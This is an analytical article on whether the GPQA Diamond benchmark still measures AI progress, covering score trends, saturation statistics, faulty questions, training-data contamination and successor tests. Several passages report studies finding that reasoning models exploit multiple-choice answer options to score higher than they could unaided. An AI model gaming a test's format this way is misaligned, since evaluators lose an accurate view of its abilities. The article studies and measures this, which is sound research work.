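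Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without o1's kind of reasoning. O1's method may not account for the whole difference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Companies also moved effort away from the older kind of model, which probably slowed its progress. If the best score had risen by 6 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, it would have been about 145 in December 2026, roughly what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in March 2025.

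## Whether GPQA Diamond is still a useful test

By 2026, the organisations that test AI models disagreed about whether GPQA Diamond was still worth running. Epoch AI's newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) said GPQA had shown "remarkable staying power" but was now "clearly saturated". Vals AI stopped running the test on new models for the same reason, and last updated its table on 1 September. In December 2025, OpenAI had said that earlier science benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, saturated or not centrally about science, and introduced a replacement, FrontierScience. But Artificial Analysis still publishes GPQA scores for new models, and Zollicoffer and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Diamond "remains a meaningful discriminator" for the best systems.

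### How close together the best models are

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again.

They measure how close the top five scores are with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by its standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks, and they call 0.7 or above "high". For Diamond they list five scores of 2025 models, from 82.9% to 87.7%, which give an index of about 0.88. But the best score has since risen by more than 8 points, so scores had at most stagnated for a time.

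The top five models in Vals AI's final table are 1.5 points apart, or three questions, and the index is 0.97. That figure is too high, because the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which is 14 for Diamond. Counting all 198 questions lowers the index to 0.64, or "moderate". Even so, the gap would need to be about three times as large to be statistically significant.

A model that scores 96% misses about eight questions, and a one-point lead is two questions. The top two entries on Artificial Analysis' list are the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at two reasoning settings. They score 96.3% and 96.1%, a difference of less than half a question. Comparing two models question by question would help, but for its lead to be statistically significant, the better model would have to get at least six questions right that the other got wrong, and none the other way around. There is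 little room for that when the other model misses only about eight questions.

### What the test still measures

Only 26 of the 138 entries in Vals AI's final table reach 90%, and scores range from 27.0% to 95.5%. The two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 78.5% and 68.9%, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. A difference like that can still help someone choose a small model to run on their own computer.

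The test also shows how cheap good answers have become. MiniMax-M3 scored 92.7% in Vals AI's runs and Claude Opus 5 scored 93.4%, a difference of one or two questions. MiniMax-M3 used more than twice as many tokens, but each output token cost about a twentieth as much. For short science questions like GPQA's, a buyer has little reason to pay more for Claude Opus 5. A buyer would probably consider it for harder work, but these scores don't measure whether it is better at that.

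GPQA Diamond also provides an unusually long record of model scores. The chemistry blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* used it to follow OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5, at 28%, to GPT-5.2, at 91%, but concluded that the field would soon need a harder test. Researchers would have learned little about the models of 2023 from a test hard enough for those of 2026, because most of the earlier models would have scored close to zero. The long record also makes Diamond useful to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which compares old models with new ones.

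### Faulty questions and the ceiling

A score of 96% may be near the highest possible, depending on how many of the 198 questions have a wrong or ambiguous official answer. In a blog post hosted by NYU, one of GPQA's creators accepts that some probably do. Experts had to agree on a question's answer for it to enter Diamond, but an expert can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reason. The creator puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, and guesses that few experts were right by accident.

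Later checks support that guess. New experts reviewed Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on AI oversight. They marked seven questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. Several of the seven had also drawn doubt from an original GPQA validator.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses statistics to flag questions whose official answer may be wrong. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, or 3.6%, slightly below the 4.6% it flagged across all the benchmarks in the audit. The official answers to flagged questions may still be correct. One flagged question asks which of four genomics problems most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The official answer names two of them, and the leading alternative adds a third.

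If models guess on faulty questions, they will get a quarter of them right on average. Suppose that 16 questions, or 8% of the test, were faulty. A model that answered every sound question correctly would then average 94%. To reach 97%, the best result Epoch AI has recorded, it would also have to guess 10 of the 16 faulty questions correctly, and the odds against that are about 600 to 1. If only seven questions were faulty, the same model would average 97.3%, so it could score 97% without unusual luck.

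The simplest explanation for the top scores is therefore that few questions are faulty, which implies that the best models now answer nearly every sound question correctly. Alternatively, more questions may be faulty, but models can infer what the writer meant. In an example from the NYU post, a quantum computing question misuses a technical term and contains a wrong formula, but a physicist who contacted GPQA's creators could still identify the intended answer from the mathematical properties it had to have. The creator argues that beyond the ceiling, higher scores would increasingly reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes.

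Testers could check this by publishing the options that leading models choose on the seven disputed questions. If the models pick the official answer about a quarter of the time, they are guessing. If they pick it much more often, they have either worked out what the question writer meant or memorised the answer. Editing a question so that a different option becomes correct would help tell these apart, since a model relying on memory would tend to stay with the old answer.

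Faulty questions hardly affect the 59.4%. Without the seven disputed questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would be between 58% and 62%, depending on how many of its answers to them matched the answer key.

### Contamination

GPQA's questions and answers are public, so a model may have been trained on them. The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which studied four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training). The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a leak only if the model wrote out another question from the same test, with all its options and the right answer, identical to the original except for capitalization and spacing.

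Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set in this way, or about 155 of the 448 questions. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced none. The researchers also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place among the four to last.

A clean result on this test is weaker evidence than a leak, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. The exact-match rule also misses reworded questions, which do get into training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for its model, Soofi S, included paraphrased GPQA questions, some of them from Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. Outsiders found them by examining the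 published dataset. During the last phase of training, the model's Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced, and its scores on other tests rose by similar amounts. If the dataset had been private, the scores alone would not have revealed the contamination. The paraphrases may have had little effect, but the developers withdrew their GPQA results anyway.

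Neither study covers the models that score 96%. Their developers don't publish the training data or base models, so outsiders can't repeat these checks. Contamination could account for some of the top scores, but a model could score 96% without it if only about seven questions are faulty. Contamination is probably not the main reason benchmarks saturate. Among the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, those with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, although only eight were private.

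Unlike faulty questions, contamination could seriously distort a score of 59.4%. If a model had memorised 34.6% of Diamond and scored 59.4% overall, it would have answered only 38% of the remaining questions correctly. GPQA had been public for seven months when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some exposure was possible. But the model got about 80 questions wrong, so it probably hadn't memorised most of the test. We couldn't infer the same about a model that got only eight wrong.

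### Help from the answer options

A multiple-choice question provides information that a scientist at work would not have, since the right answer is among the options and the wrong ones may look wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which random guessing would score 25%. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger test inspired by GPQA and written with the help of language models, on which guessing would score 10%.

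*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that every model beat chance when it saw only the answer options. On SuperGPQA, some models scored about as well without the question as with it. The paper covers SuperGPQA and two other tests, but not GPQA. SuperGPQA's weakness doesn't carry over to GPQA, whose creators took steps to prevent such shortcuts.

Chandak and colleagues tested Diamond itself with the answer options removed. Human reviewers first selected 126 questions specific enough to have a single answer without them. Models then wrote their own answers, and another language model checked each one against the official answer. Scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60%. All the models tested were from mid-2025 or earlier. Some open models also fell sharply in the ranking.

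Part of that drop comes from losing lucky guesses. A model that can answer 60% of questions unaided and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options. The remaining 10 points or more must come from other uses of the options. Some of these are fairly harmless. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually solve the problem first and look again if their result isn't among the choices, as a student would in an exam. This catches calculation slips, but a user who asks the question without options would get the wrong first answer.

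*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, including Diamond, and varied whether the models saw the options before reasoning, afterwards or not at all. On questions that a program could grade without options, the larger models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first. The gap was widest for reasoning models. Choosing the option closest to their own result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. These figures pool all the benchmarks, so the effect on Diamond could be much smaller. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their scores were a good indicator of their scores without options.

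This criticism applies to the 59.4% as much as to the 96%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the answer options before it reasoned, and would probably have scored well below 59.4% without them. The comparison with human experts is less affected because they saw the same options, though a model may be better at exploiting them.

### Short questions and scientific work

Each GPQA question takes an expert minutes or hours to answer, includes everything the solver needs, and has a known answer. Scientists spend much of their time on other work, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and working out why it failed. GPQA doesn't test those abilities, so neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4% nor a perfect score would measure them.

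Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on an Epoch AI podcast that people had expected too much of GPQA. In Burnham's view, a model that does well on it can be relied on to answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, and there was never reason to expect more. His colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks, was more critical, saying that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would reach 50% on such questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than followed. He thought that researchers keep designing tests to capture something broad, then find that high scores don't bring the usefulness they expected.

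Burnham's narrower reading is easier to defend. On that reading, saturation shows that models can now do this kind of task, and Adamczewski's experience is a good reason not to conclude more than that. His disappointment applies directly to models of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was within 10 points of the score he describes.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* makes a related complaint, that the test rewards specialist knowledge. People from other fields who reason well may still fail its questions because they lack an obscure fact. This would undermine Anthropic's description of the 59.4% as a result in "graduate-level reasoning". But o1's large gains in physics suggest that many of the questions also need careful calculation. GPQA tests both knowledge and reasoning, and a single score can't show how much each contributed.

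### The successors

Humanity's Last Exam keeps GPQA's approach but is bigger, broader and harder. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers. With this many questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is 1 point at a score of 50%, compared with 3.6 for Diamond, so the test can detect smaller differences between models. The short-answer questions also remove the help that models get from seeing the options. But every question has a known, easily checked solution, so the exam leaves out the same parts of scientific work as GPQA.

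OpenAI's FrontierScience is closer to research. It has two parts, neither of them multiple-choice. Olympiad medallists wrote the first, which asks for short answers to difficult theoretical problems. The second consists of the research tasks on which GPT-5.2 scored 25%. GPT-5 grades each research task out of 10, with credit for correct intermediate steps, and a model needs at least 7 points to pass. OpenAI wrote more than 700 questions but published only 160, withholding the rest to help detect contamination.

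GPT-5.2 also led on the Olympiad part at launch, scoring 77% to 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have probably raised these scores, but even the best model then had much more room to improve on the research part than the little that remained on GPQA.

FrontierScience leaves room for improvement, but its scores are less precise. The published research set has 60 tasks, so a score of 25% means 15 passes, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. Akhtar and colleagues found that small tests tend to saturate sooner, and that tests with open-ended answers saturate about as much as multiple-choice ones. Marking open-ended answers is also less certain than checking a multiple-choice letter, and OpenAI used one of its own models to do it. OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience doesn't test whether a model can come up with a new hypothesis or work with real experimental equipment.

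Epoch AI's newsletter proposes giving up at least one feature of the classic reasoning test: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading or problems that human experts can already solve. Its FrontierMath: Open Problems drops the last of these by using mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can check a proposed solution. The newsletter also suggests entering AI work in contests that people already judge, such as best-paper awards at research conferences. Either approach would produce a few individual results to study instead of a percentage, and would take more time and money than running GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.
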